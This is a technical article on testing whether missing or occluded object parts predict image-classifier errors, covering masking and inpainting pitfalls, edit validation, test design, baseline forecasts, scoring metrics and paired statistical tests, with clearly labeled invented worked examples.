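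Patches are too coarse to remove small parts precisely. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that overlapped the unwanted region, so removing a nose that touches four patches removes a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The grid can be coarser in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding misleading cues in such models, has to work with squares of 28 by 28 pixels in Qwen2-VL because that model merges its patches in groups of four.

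The stage at which tokens are removed also matters. *SpurLens* drops them before the image encoder mixes information between patches. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) hides tokens from the language model after the encoder has processed the image, so information about the hidden region may already have spread to the other tokens. The paper compares this method with several other ways of removing a patch, but leaves out generated fills because their behaviour depends on the program that generates them.

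Convolutional networks have no tokens to drop, so Balasubramanian and Feizi devised a substitute called layer masking, which carries the mask through the network along with the picture. At each layer, it fills a narrow strip inside the masked region with the average of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp edge. It also discards results that depend only on the masked region. With half of the small squares removed, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70%, though transformers still performed better.

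Retraining is another remedy. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out, most of the bias disappeared. But the retrained network may make different errors from the network people will use.

Sridhar and colleagues argue that neither retraining nor a new design is necessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a simple correction, $Wz + b$, to its logits $z$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the network's original output for the whole image. On one of their medical image datasets, the bias measure was 0.170 with black patches and 0.097 with patches of the average colour. MCal reduced it to 0.009. Blocking attention to the masked patches, which worked well for Jain and colleagues on ImageNet, only reduced it to 0.150. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody knows how the bias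 varies with the type of network and the variety of the data.

MCal was made for explanations and is risky for forecasting errors. It learns to restore the original label whatever is missing, so it may cancel some of the real effect of losing a part. The classifier in use also lacks this correction unless its operators add it.

### Pasting an object over the part

Images used to predict errors from hidden parts should cover those parts with the kind of object that will hide them in practice. For example, face recognition researchers draw digital face masks over the nose and mouth. The added object also affects the classifier's output, and this effect can be larger than that of losing the part.

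*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, April 2026) tested how much the appearance of the occluder matters, using photographs of 196 types of car and a classifier built on DINOv2, a vision transformer. A program generated irregular blobs that covered up to 90% of the picture, and the researchers filled them with plain grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. Vegetation and rubble harmed a classifier trained on unobstructed cars far more than grey did. Smoke, which has less texture, did less harm than vegetation or rubble. In heat maps, the classifier still focused on the visible parts of the car when the blobs were grey, but it often focused on the vegetation or rubble instead, which may explain the difference.

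The researchers then used grey to reduce the errors caused by occlusion. Their system, OASIC, looks for regions that don't resemble clean pictures of cars and paints them grey. It also estimates how much of the picture is covered and selects a classifier trained for that amount of grey. Measured by the area under the curve of accuracy across all levels of occlusion, OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained on clean pictures and 18.5 points higher than one trained on pictures with vegetation. These gains come from both the grey paint and the choice of classifier, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy was due to distraction alone.

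The occluder is also harder to find when it covers more of the picture. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, the detector scored 95.6 when vegetation covered 20% of the picture, but 66.8 when it covered 80%.

A tester who measures part effects with grey patches will therefore expect too few errors from cars behind hedges. The blobs in *OASIC* did not follow the outlines of parts, so the study doesn't show whether the gap is as large when a branch covers only a headlight. Until somebody measures that, it is safer to paste several real occluders over the same part and forecast errors separately for each type.

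### Erasing the part with generated background

An inpainting program fills a masked region with new content that fits its surroundings. Badisa and Channappayya (*Inpainting the Gaps*, 2024) used inpainting to remove object parts from PartImageNet photographs, in up to 32 combinations per photograph. The inpainted pictures were statistically closer to the originals than pictures with flat masks were. One standard vision transformer gave better logits on the inpainted pictures than on the masked ones. For two transformers whose training involved partial views or missing patches, inpainting made little difference.

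The biggest danger is that the inpainting program redraws the part it was meant to remove. These programs are built to make a picture look complete, so they may fill a gap in the middle of a dog's face with a new nose. Badisa and Channappayya compared six programs by eye and found that two of them, LaMa and ZITS, redrew the missing parts. The researchers chose MI-GAN, which blended the gap into the background. If a tester misses a redrawn part, the classifier may give the same label because the part is still there, and the part will wrongly appear unnecessary.

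The program may also fill the gap with an unrelated object. *CrimEdit* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary inpainting models often place random objects inside the mask, and that prompts such as "empty" or "background" don't reliably prevent this. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limits inpainting to half of the picture because larger fills often add another object. It masks whole patches because it found that inpainting works badly on scattered single pixels.

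Asking for a specific replacement is even less reliable. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a program that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace the seals with boats in 44 pictures. It produced a plausible boat in only 20 of them and erased the seal without adding a boat in the other 24. The detector still reported a seal in half of the pictures with plausible boats. Given two nearly identical edits, it reported nothing in one and a seal with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. The result of a single edit can therefore depend on chance, so a tester should generate several versions with different random seeds.

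General image editors take instructions in words. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, marked objects in red and told Google's Nano Banana 2 to remove only the marked object. When it removed a television, it also removed the pink glow that the television's lights cast on the wall. This is correct for a forecast about absence, since a missing television casts no glow, but it does not meet the definition of the part effect, which requires the rest of the picture to stay the same.

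Simpler removal tools change only the pixels inside the mask, so they can leave traces of the object outside it, such as a car's shadow on the road. Jeon and colleagues explain that newer tools train on pairs of photographs of the same scene, with and without an object, to learn what else changes when the object is removed.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to choose a tool for removing objects such as vehicles from the camera frames of driving systems. Five annotators rated a sample of 100 edits from three tools on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the realism of each edited frame before seeing the original, then compared the two.

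| Mean rating | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, edited frame alone | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Object gone and gap filled well | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Shadows, reflections and glare gone | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Rest of the frame preserved | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear, which can edit beyond the mask, did best on every question, with its largest lead on shadows, reflections and glare. Manalu and colleagues still inspected its output and excluded a scene if the object remained visible, if the filled-in area had serious flaws, or if something else still showed that the object had been there, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillights.

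These ratings may not hold for parts, because the tools in this comparison removed whole objects. A program may be more likely to redraw a nose removed from a dog than a car removed from a road, because a dog without a nose is a rarer sight than a road without a car.

### Rendering an object without the part

With a 3D model, the tester can delete the part and render the scene again with the same camera and lighting. The part's shadow disappears too, and nothing else changes by accident. The tester can also place an occluder at an exact position in front of the part. Rendering is the cleanest way to isolate a part's effect, but the object is artificial. For a classifier trained on photographs, even a complete rendered dog may fall outside the training distribution. Training the classifier on incomplete rendered objects, as in FunnyBirds, solves this problem but produces a classifier unlike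 most of those in use.

### Checking the edits

Since every fill has faults, the tester should check the edited images before running the classifier on them. A tester who already knows which edits caused errors may be tempted to discard the inconvenient ones.

**1. Compare the pixels outside the mask.** Wen and colleagues widened each mask slightly and calculated the difference between the original and the edited picture over the remaining pixels. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

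$$\mathrm{PSNR}_{\text{out}} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{E_{\text{out}}},$$

where $E_{\text{out}}$ is the average squared difference between pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An average of 6.5 gives about 40 decibels, and smaller differences give higher values. A low value is a reason to look at the picture, not to reject it automatically, because correctly removing a shadow also changes pixels outside the mask. The tester could instead copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask. That guarantees that nothing else has changed, but it brings back the shadow and may leave a visible seam.

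**2. People who don't know about the edit should check the edited picture.** They should name the object and the parts they can see. If they list a nose that was meant to be removed, the program has redrawn it. If they mention a smudge, the classifier may be responding to the smudge too. Wen and colleagues had two annotators per picture view the edit beside the original, with the target marked in red, and judge whether the target was gone. This catches failed removals, but people who know where to look can't tell whether an unsuspecting viewer would notice anything odd. Hundreds of people later described the scenes without knowing that some were edited, but they were asked what was happening, not which parts they could see. A side-by-side comparison is still useful afterwards for finding leftover shadows and reflections.

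**3. Control edits.** Suppose that a grey patch over a dog's nose lowers the margin by 1.7. Patches of the same size and shape on the flank, a leg and the grass lower it by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, an average of 0.6. About 1.1 of the loss is then due to hiding the nose, and the rest to the patch itself. This is only an estimate, since the flank and the leg also contain some evidence for the breed. For a generated fill, the tester can make a control by having the same program erase and refill a piece of empty background.

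Whether to subtract the control depends on which pictures the forecast covers. If it covers pictures of dogs whose noses are really missing, 1.1 is the better estimate, because those pictures have no grey patch. If it covers the grey-patched pictures, the tester needs the full 1.7, because the part of the loss caused by the patch also reduces the margin.

**4. The tester should repeat the test with a second fill.** Wen and colleagues studied which objects matter most in people's and vision-language models' descriptions of a scene. They redid all 1,306 of their removals with MAT, an older inpainting program that works on a different principle and sometimes leaves visible flaws. With both programs, the 19 models depended more on an object's size than people did, so this result isn't caused by the quirks of one program. Agreement between black and dark grey fills would be much weaker evidence,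 because those two share most of their faults. If two very different fills disagree, as they did when Lei You ranked the parts of FunnyBirds, the tester should limit the forecast to the fill that best matches the real situation.

Discarding bad edits also limits which parts the test includes. Wen and colleagues excluded objects that covered more than 30% of the picture, because removing them tends to make the editor add things that weren't there. That is sensible, but a forecast tested only on parts that are easy to erase may fail on the others.

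### When the true label is in doubt

Counting a classifier's errors requires a correct label for each image. Hiding part of an object doesn't change that label. A corgi behind a fence is still a corgi, though the visible pixels may not be enough for anyone to tell. At the highest level of occlusion in *OASIC*, the classifier had to tell apart 196 types of car using only a tenth of the picture. Some of its errors there may have been unavoidable for any classifier because too little information was left.

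Removing a part may change what the object is. A car without wheels is still a car, but a bicycle without wheels is arguably just a frame. Some ImageNet classes are parts, such as "car wheel" and "space bar". According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), some ImageNet pictures of space bars and typewriter keyboards are nearly identical. If a tester erases the space bar from a picture labeled "space bar", "typewriter keyboard" is a better answer than the official label.

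A flip can therefore be correct. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues erased whole seals and filled in ice or water, the detector found no seals in 36 of 44 pictures. They call this a flip rate of 82%, but finding no seals was correct because none were left. The other eight pictures are worth checking for a detector mistake or an incomplete removal. Swapped parts are harder to judge, because neither species name is clearly right for a bird with the body of one species and the head of another, as in some of the edits by Tomczyk and colleagues.

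The people who check the edits can help decide whether the original label still applies. If most of them still choose it from a list of plausible classes, the tester can keep it. If their answers are split, the tester can accept every label that fits the visible parts or score the picture separately. For dog breeds or bird species, the checkers need to be experts, and a different group should label the unedited pictures to show how many mistakes people make when nothing is missing.

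In a hypothetical test of 200 edited pictures, viewers keep the original label for 160 and disagree about the other 40. The network gives a different label from the original for 50 pictures, including 30 of the disputed ones. If every changed label counts as an error, the error rate is 25%, but on the 160 undisputed pictures it is 12.5%. A forecast of 25% would match the first rate but be double the second, so the rule for disputed labels has to be set before the test.

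## Running and scoring the test

The tester has to make several decisions, including which rule to use for disputed labels, before the network processes any edited test image. The test has six steps.

1. **Choose the classes and photographs.** Keep a photograph if the network labels it correctly and the part is clearly visible. An image that the network already mislabels can't flip. Record how many photographs this excludes, because the forecast doesn't cover them.
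2. **Split the photographs into a measuring set and a testing set.** All edits of one photograph go into the same set, and so do near-duplicates, such as two shots of the same dog. The exception is a forecast about new combinations of parts in familiar photographs.
3. **Write down the forecast.** Measure the part effects on the measuring set. Then give every planned test image a probability of error, and flag the images on which the network should fail. The same dated file names the version of the network, the fill, the rival forecasts and the scoring measures.
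4. **Make and check the edits,** including the control edits.
5. **Run the network** on all originals and edited images, and save every logit.
6. **Score the forecast and its rivals** on the same images.

*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tests whether classifiers withhold an answer when a decisive part is missing, and it is much stricter in the first step. It keeps a picture only if the visible parts match exactly one class and removing one of them would leave at least two possible classes. A program picks one such part at random, so nobody can favour parts that suit a forecast. It greys out the part before any component of the system processes the picture, including the one that locates parts. This selection makes errors more common than they would be with ordinary missing parts, so the test's error rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

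Writing predictions down in advance also makes it harder to overlook results that contradict them. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied whether a label's stability under mild edits, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, helps to detect errors. Before their main stress tests, they specified five predictions, including that no stability score would detect errors in unaltered pictures better than the network's own confidence. That prediction failed on one group of networks, where a score that averages the confidence over shifted and mirrored copies detected errors better.

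In the fifth step, saving an edited photograph can by itself change the label the network gives it. When Kalita and Singh recompressed pictures as JPEG files, four convolutional networks changed 21.7% of their labels on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. On two datasets with larger pictures, the networks changed 3.2% and 5.1% of their labels. The tester should therefore resize and compress the originals in the same way as the edited images, and only then check which originals the network labels correctly.

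Putting the original and edited photographs through the same processing may not remove every unintended difference between them. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with 452 photographs and their edited copies, each with one essential part removed. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish originals from copies using the internal activity of a vision-language model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.727 with activity from the location of the missing part and 0.734 with activity from a control box far away. The edits may therefore have left traces throughout the picture, and a network could respond to those as well as to the missing part.

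### Forecasts that ignore the parts

A part forecast is worth the effort only if it beats forecasts that need no knowledge of parts. Three simple forecasts of this kind use the area covered, the original margin and the class's usual error rate.

**Area covered.** Errors become more likely as more of an object is hidden. Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, measured this effect on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of 12 kinds of rigid object, such as cars and chairs. They placed one black rectangle inside the box around each object and enlarged it in steps of 10% of the box. Their network estimates which way an object faces, and they counted an estimate as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the true direction.

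| Share of the box covered | 0% | about 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct orientation | 79.8% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 44.0% | 20.4% |

Covering 40% of the box lowered accuracy by only 5 points, while going from 50% to 80% lowered it by another 50. A forecast based on area would therefore work well on a test that mixes lightly and heavily covered objects, but it would help little in predicting which of a thousand small covers, each the size of a nose or a headlight, will cause an error.

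The sweep measures orientation estimates, not class labels. A half-hidden car may be easy to recognise as a car even when its direction is unclear. The network also trained on pictures with random patches covered, which probably helped it cope with small rectangles. For class scores, area may be a stronger alternative predictor, since Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that removing the larger parts in PASCAL-Part also did more damage.

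The effect of hiding a given area also depends on the occluder and the network. The same network was right 63.0% of the time when realistic occluders hid 60 to 80% of the object, but 44.0% of the time when a rectangle covered 70% of the box around it. The comparison is rough because one area is a share of the object and the other a share of the box. A second network was slightly worse on uncovered objects but reached 70.6% with realistic occluders at the 60 to 80% level, although it used larger pictures and had trained on overlapping data. A tester who wants a fair comparison with hidden area as a predictor should therefore fit the relation between area and errors on the measuring set.

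The original-margin forecast flags the photographs with the smallest margins before editing, whatever part is missing. It takes one run per photograph and is hard to improve on. Across four convolutional networks and four datasets, Kalita and Singh measured how well several scores separate wrong answers from right ones on unaltered pictures. The margin scored 0.874 and the highest softmax probability 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing. Their stability score needs seven runs per picture but scored lower, at 0.819. Among pictures with the same margin, the size of the logit change under the edits was almost useless for detecting errors, at 0.515.

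These figures are for errors on whole pictures, and removing a nose changes a picture more than a slight blur does. But they show that an elaborate measurement can add little information beyond the margin.

Kalita and Singh also give a way to choose a safe margin. They prove that an edit can flip a label only if

$$m(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

where $\Delta$ is the list of changes in all the logits and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tester removes the nose from 199 corgi photographs, calculates the right-hand side for each, and finds that the 190th smallest value is 3.4. For a new photograph of the same kind, the chance that its margin exceeds 3.4 and the label still flips is at most 5%. Kalita and Singh tested this rule with their mild edits, and the bound held in all 84 runs. The guarantee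 covers both events together, so the error rate among the photographs above 3.4 could be higher than 5%.

The margin is least useful for predicting confident mistakes. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the highest softmax probability reduces everything the network computes to one number. In a common vision transformer, the last layer represents a picture with 768 numbers, and small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave that probability almost unchanged. The tester should also score photographs with large margins separately, because the margin forecast predicts no errors there and a part forecast can add the most.

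One baseline predicts errors from each class's usual error rate. Suppose a network mislabels 20% of ordinary corgi photographs and 2% of school buses. A forecast that flags every corgi will catch many errors without any information about noses. A stronger baseline uses each class's error rate after part removals in the measuring set.

A part forecast can beat each rival separately and still add nothing to all of them combined, because it usually includes the margin. To check this, the tester can use the measuring set to fit a simple statistical model that predicts flips from area, margin and class, then add the part effect and see whether the test scores improve. When Kalita and Singh added stability scores to a model with confidence and margin, its ability to detect errors changed by only 0.001.

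### Two forecasts for 800 images

All numbers in this example are invented. A tester makes four edits of each of 200 photographs, and the network mislabels 120 of the 800 edited images. The part forecast and the margin forecast each flag 100 images. Because the four edits of a photograph share one original margin, the margin forecast flags all four edits of 25 photographs.

| Invented results | Part forecast | Margin forecast | 100 random flags |
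|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Precision | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| Recall | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| False alarms | 40 | 55 | 85 |
| False alarms as a share of the 680 correct images | 5.9% | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the forecast flagged. Neither is enough alone, because a forecast can reach 100% precision by flagging only one obvious failure, or 100% recall by flagging every image. Both also depend on the threshold the tester sets for flagging an image.

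Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a forecast can score well on it without identifying any of the classifier's errors. The part forecast is correct for 700 of the 800 images (60 errors and 640 correct labels), and the margin forecast is correct for 670. A forecast that the classifier makes no errors would be correct for 680, more than the margin forecast.

A tester who can inspect only 100 images finds 15 more errors with the part forecast than with the margin forecast. To find 60 errors with the margin forecast, they would have to inspect at least 134 images, and probably more, since the next images in its ranking are less likely to be errors. But the part forecast requires someone to outline parts, edit the measuring set and check the edits. That work is probably worthwhile if the errors are vehicles that a driving system misses and the tester will reuse the measurements.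 For a single round of quick inspections, the margin forecast may be good enough. The part forecast still misses 60 errors, so the tester can't use it to certify the unflagged images as safe.

### Scoring rankings and probabilities

Precision and recall judge only the flags. Other measures judge the ranking of the parts, the ranking of the images or the stated probabilities.

Rank correlation, which Hesse and colleagues use to score rankings of parts, is unreliable for a single picture. Five parts have only 120 possible orders, and eight of these have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true one, so a random order does that well about 7% of the time. Averaging over many pictures reduces the effect of chance, but the measure still ignores the margin, which is its main flaw. A forecast can rank all five parts perfectly in a picture whose label stays the same after every removal. The measure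 also penalises swapping two neighbours in the ranking by the same amount whether their effects are nearly equal or very different.

**The area under the ROC curve** is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified image has a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The measure needs no threshold. If the tester uses only the flags from the example, the part forecast scores 0.72 and the margin forecast 0.65.

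The measure doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a forecast look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Suppose the classifier got only 12 of the 800 images wrong, and the part forecast still caught half of those errors and raised false alarms at the same rate. The area would stay at 0.72, but precision would fall from 60% to about 11%. A forecast can also get a high value only by telling difficult photographs from easy ones. To test knowledge of parts, the tester should compare edits of the same photograph, where the margin forecast does no better than chance.

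Some studies instead use the area under the risk-coverage curve. This curve shows the error rate among the remaining answers as the tester discards the most doubtful ones. Shin and Kim warn that a more accurate network gets a better value even if the ranking of answers by doubt is no better. To make networks comparable, they subtract the best value possible at each network's error rate.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

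$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of an error in image $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose that the part forecast had given its flagged images a 60% risk and the others 8.6%, and that the margin forecast had used 45% and 10.7%. These match the error rates in the example.

| Invented forecast | Brier score |
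|---|---|
| 15% for every image | 0.128 |
| Margin forecast with probabilities | 0.115 |
| Part forecast with probabilities | 0.099 |
| Part forecast, 100% if flagged and 0% if not | 0.125 |

When the part forecast is stated as certainties, its Brier score is barely better than that of a forecast that gives every image the average risk. The Brier score therefore reflects overconfidence, which the area under the ROC curve misses. But a single Brier score doesn't show whether a poor result comes from the ranking or the probabilities, and it looks excellent whenever errors are rare. If 1% of images are errors, a constant forecast of 1% scores 0.0099 without distinguishing any image from another. The tester should always report the constant forecast's score alongside the part forecast's.

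### Is the difference more than luck?

Because both forecasts cover the same images, the tester can compare them image by image. Suppose the two forecasts have 40 flagged images in common, and 30 of those are errors. The 800 images then divide as follows.

| Invented counts | Margin forecast right | Margin forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Part forecast right** | 625 | 75 |
| **Part forecast wrong** | 45 | 55 |

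McNemar's test uses only the 120 images on which exactly one forecast is right. If the forecasts were equally good, each would win about half of these. The test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

$$z = \frac{75 - 45}{\sqrt{75 + 45}} = 2.74.$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.006, so two equally good forecasts would seldom differ this much.

The version of the test matters when there are few disagreements. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study in which a condition appeared in seven children and disappeared in one. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, and the exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070. They recommend a compromise called mid-p, which gives 0.039. Its rate of false findings never exceeded the nominal 5% in 9,595 scenarios, whereas the exact version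 often missed real differences. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, uses the exact version because it is valid for any number of disagreements, and 20 of the study's 114 comparisons had fewer than ten. It warns that random resampling can make so few cases look like a stable result. Mid-p seems the better default for comparing forecasts, unless a false claim of superiority would be harmful.

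All these versions wrongly assume that the 800 images are independent. Four edits of one photograph share the same dog, pose, lighting and original margin. If the margin is small, several edits may flip at once, and the margin forecast will be right or wrong about them together.

Suppose that the 120 disagreements come in threes. The part forecast alone is right about three edits in each of 25 photographs, and the margin forecast alone is right about three edits in each of 15. The evidence is then a score of 25 to 15 among 40 photographs. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which faced the same problem with several answers from each pair of respondents, uses an adjusted McNemar test by Durkalski and colleagues:

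$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}.$$

For photograph $k$, $n_k$ is the number of edits, $b_k$ is the number on which only the part forecast is right, and $c_k$ is the number on which only the margin forecast is right. The result is 2.5, and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.11, so the lead could easily be luck. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) uses a similar extension of the test, grouping the cases by the pair of doctors who read them.

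The tester can also resample by photograph, a method called the cluster bootstrap. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with text, describes the procedure, which for this test would run as follows:

1. Draw 200 photographs at random from the 200 test photographs, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all four edits of a photograph each time it appears, with the results of both forecasts.
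3. Recalculate both scores and their difference.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

In the example, the part forecast caught 15 more errors than the other forecast. Treating the images as independent gives an interval of roughly 2 to 28 for this difference. If the errors that only one forecast caught also occur in groups of three, resampling by photograph gives roughly −8 to 38.

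The size of this correction varies too much to guess. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large in three language-model tests. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals in groups of six related pairs, resampling whole groups made the intervals 11 to 27% wider but left the ranking of the models unchanged. The 452 items of Luo and colleagues come from only 175 photographs. They resampled by photograph when they analysed the model's internal activity, but their McNemar tests treat the items as independent.

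It is cheaper to plan for this than to discover it afterwards. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of paired observations needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level:

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average difference between the two forecasts and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of that difference. In the example, the test needs about 830 images if they are independent. If the disagreements occur in groups of three, the unit to count is the photograph, and the test needs about 620 photographs instead of 200. Adding photographs therefore improves the comparison more than adding edits of the same photographs.

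### Patterns in the results

The scores can show that a forecast failed, but finding the reason takes a comparison across types of edit, margins and photographs.

| Result | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Control edits cause as many flips as part removals | The network reacts to the fill or to traces of editing | Repeat with a very different fill |
| The forecast works for single removals but not for joint ones | The parts back each other up or work only together, or a third class takes the lead | Remove parts in pairs and forecast every class's logit |
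| The part forecast does no better than the margin | Part effects vary little between pictures, or their estimates are too noisy | Compare edits of the same photograph |
| The order of the parts is right but the flips are wrong | The forecast has the wrong size for the part effects, or leaves out gains by rival classes | Plot forecast margins against measured ones |
| The area under the ROC curve is high but the Brier score is poor | The ranking is good but the probabilities are too extreme or too cautious | Rescale the probabilities on the measuring set, then test on new photographs |
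| The forecast works on the measuring set but not on the testing set | The measuring set is too small or differs in pose, breed or background | Compare the two sets and measure more photographs |
| Many errors occur in photographs with large margins | The occluder or the fill resembles another class | Look at which wrong labels appear |
| Hardly any removal causes a flip | Other parts are sufficient, or the editing program redrew the part | Ask people which parts they can see, then remove parts in groups |
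| A few photographs account for most of the errors | Those photographs had small margins or unusual views from the start | Score by photograph and add new ones |

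## How well forecasts by people and programs have done

The studies that come closest to fully testing whether missing parts can be used to predict errors each leave out at least one step. Several use unedited photographs, so they can show that errors are more common when a feature is missing, but not that its absence causes them. Where researchers have made the comparison, knowing which features are missing has usually predicted errors only a little better than plain confidence scores.

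### Features that are missing when the network errs

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, looked for features whose absence goes with errors. Their method, Barlow, analysed the mistakes of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet as follows:

1. Run every photograph through a second, "robust" ResNet-50, which has learned to keep its labels under small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels. People can more easily tell what the features of such a network respond to. Record the features in the layer just before the logits.
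2. Collect the photographs of one class, such as purses, and mark those that the standard network gets wrong.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about which photographs it gets wrong.
4. Fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about these features, to split the photographs into groups with different error rates.
5. To find out what a feature in the tree responds to, look at the photographs that activate it most, with heat maps and with copies altered to exaggerate the feature.

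For purses, the tree split the photographs by a feature that responds to buckles. The network mislabelled 30.9% of all the photographs, but 41.8% of those with a weak buckle response. This group contained 64% of the errors. These figures imply that the group made up about 47% of the photographs and that the error rate in the rest was about 21%, roughly half the rate in the group.

A weak buckle response is a poor predictor of errors on individual purse photographs. A tester who flagged every such photograph would have a recall of 64% and a precision of 42%, so most of the flagged photographs would be false alarms. The area under the ROC curve would be about 0.62. These figures overstate how well the rule works, because the decision tree chose the feature and threshold using the same photographs. Singla and colleagues analyzed ImageNet's training photographs because there are about 1,300 per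 class, compared with only 50 in the validation set. The network had already learned from these photographs, so its errors on new ones may follow a different pattern.

Barlow can also group photographs by the network's answer. Of the photographs that the network labelled "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, 20.9% showed something else. Among those with a weak response to dog collars, 31.8% did. A missing collar is therefore a reason to trust this label less, even though a collar isn't part of a dog.

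Singla and colleagues counted a group of photographs as important if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the average for the class and it contained more than 20% of the errors. When they grouped photographs by true class, a decision tree with one question found such a group for 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a tree up to three questions deep did so for 90%. When they grouped photographs by the network's answer, the shares were 21% and 65%. Deeper trees can also more easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

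This evidence doesn't prove that a missing buckle causes errors. Purses without buckles may more often be soft cloth bags that resemble another class, or they may be photographed from behind. Either could cause both the buckle feature's weak response and the error. The buckle feature also comes from the robust network, and the standard network may not compute a similar one. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and say it is meant to guide engineers rather than predict failures.

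To test whether a missing buckle causes errors, one could erase the buckle from purses that the network labels correctly and make control edits elsewhere on the same purses. A factory that wants to know what its inspection camera will do when a buckle has fallen off needs this kind of causal evidence. A correlation is enough to forecast errors on new photographs from the same kind of source, even if the buckle just tends to appear in easy pictures.

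### Working back from a single error

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) take a single mislabelled picture and look for concepts to add or remove that would correct its label. For example, if a network labels a zebra "African hunting dog", adding more stripes may correct the label.

The researchers began with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, they collected 100 pictures that show it and 100 that don't, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal activity. The classifier gives a direction $c_i$ in that activity which corresponds to more of the concept. They then search for the amounts $w_i$ that correct the label with as few and as small changes as possible:

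$$\min_{w}\; L\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2.$$

Here $b(x)$ is the activity the picture produces in a late layer, $t$ is the rest of the network, and $L$ measures how far the output is from the correct label $y$. The last two terms penalise large changes and changes to many concepts. Limits on $w_i$ stop the search from adding a concept the picture already shows or removing one it lacks.

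To check the answers, the researchers trained 20 animal classifiers, each with a planted dependence. For one of them, every training photograph of a dog also showed snow, and the researchers collected photographs of dogs without snow that this classifier got wrong. Across the 20 classifiers, the planted cue was among the method's top three concepts 95% of the time, compared with 73% for an older method called CoCoX and 2% for random picks. The rate fell to 4% when they applied the method to a control classifier without the planted dependence, so the method detects something about the classifier and not just the lack of snow in the pictures.

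These errors come from something missing, and the cause is known because the researchers introduced it deliberately. But the method explains errors rather than forecasting them, since it needs the picture, the correct label and the knowledge that the network got it wrong. A confidence score is therefore not an alternative to it, because people use confidence to flag possible errors when the correct label is unknown.

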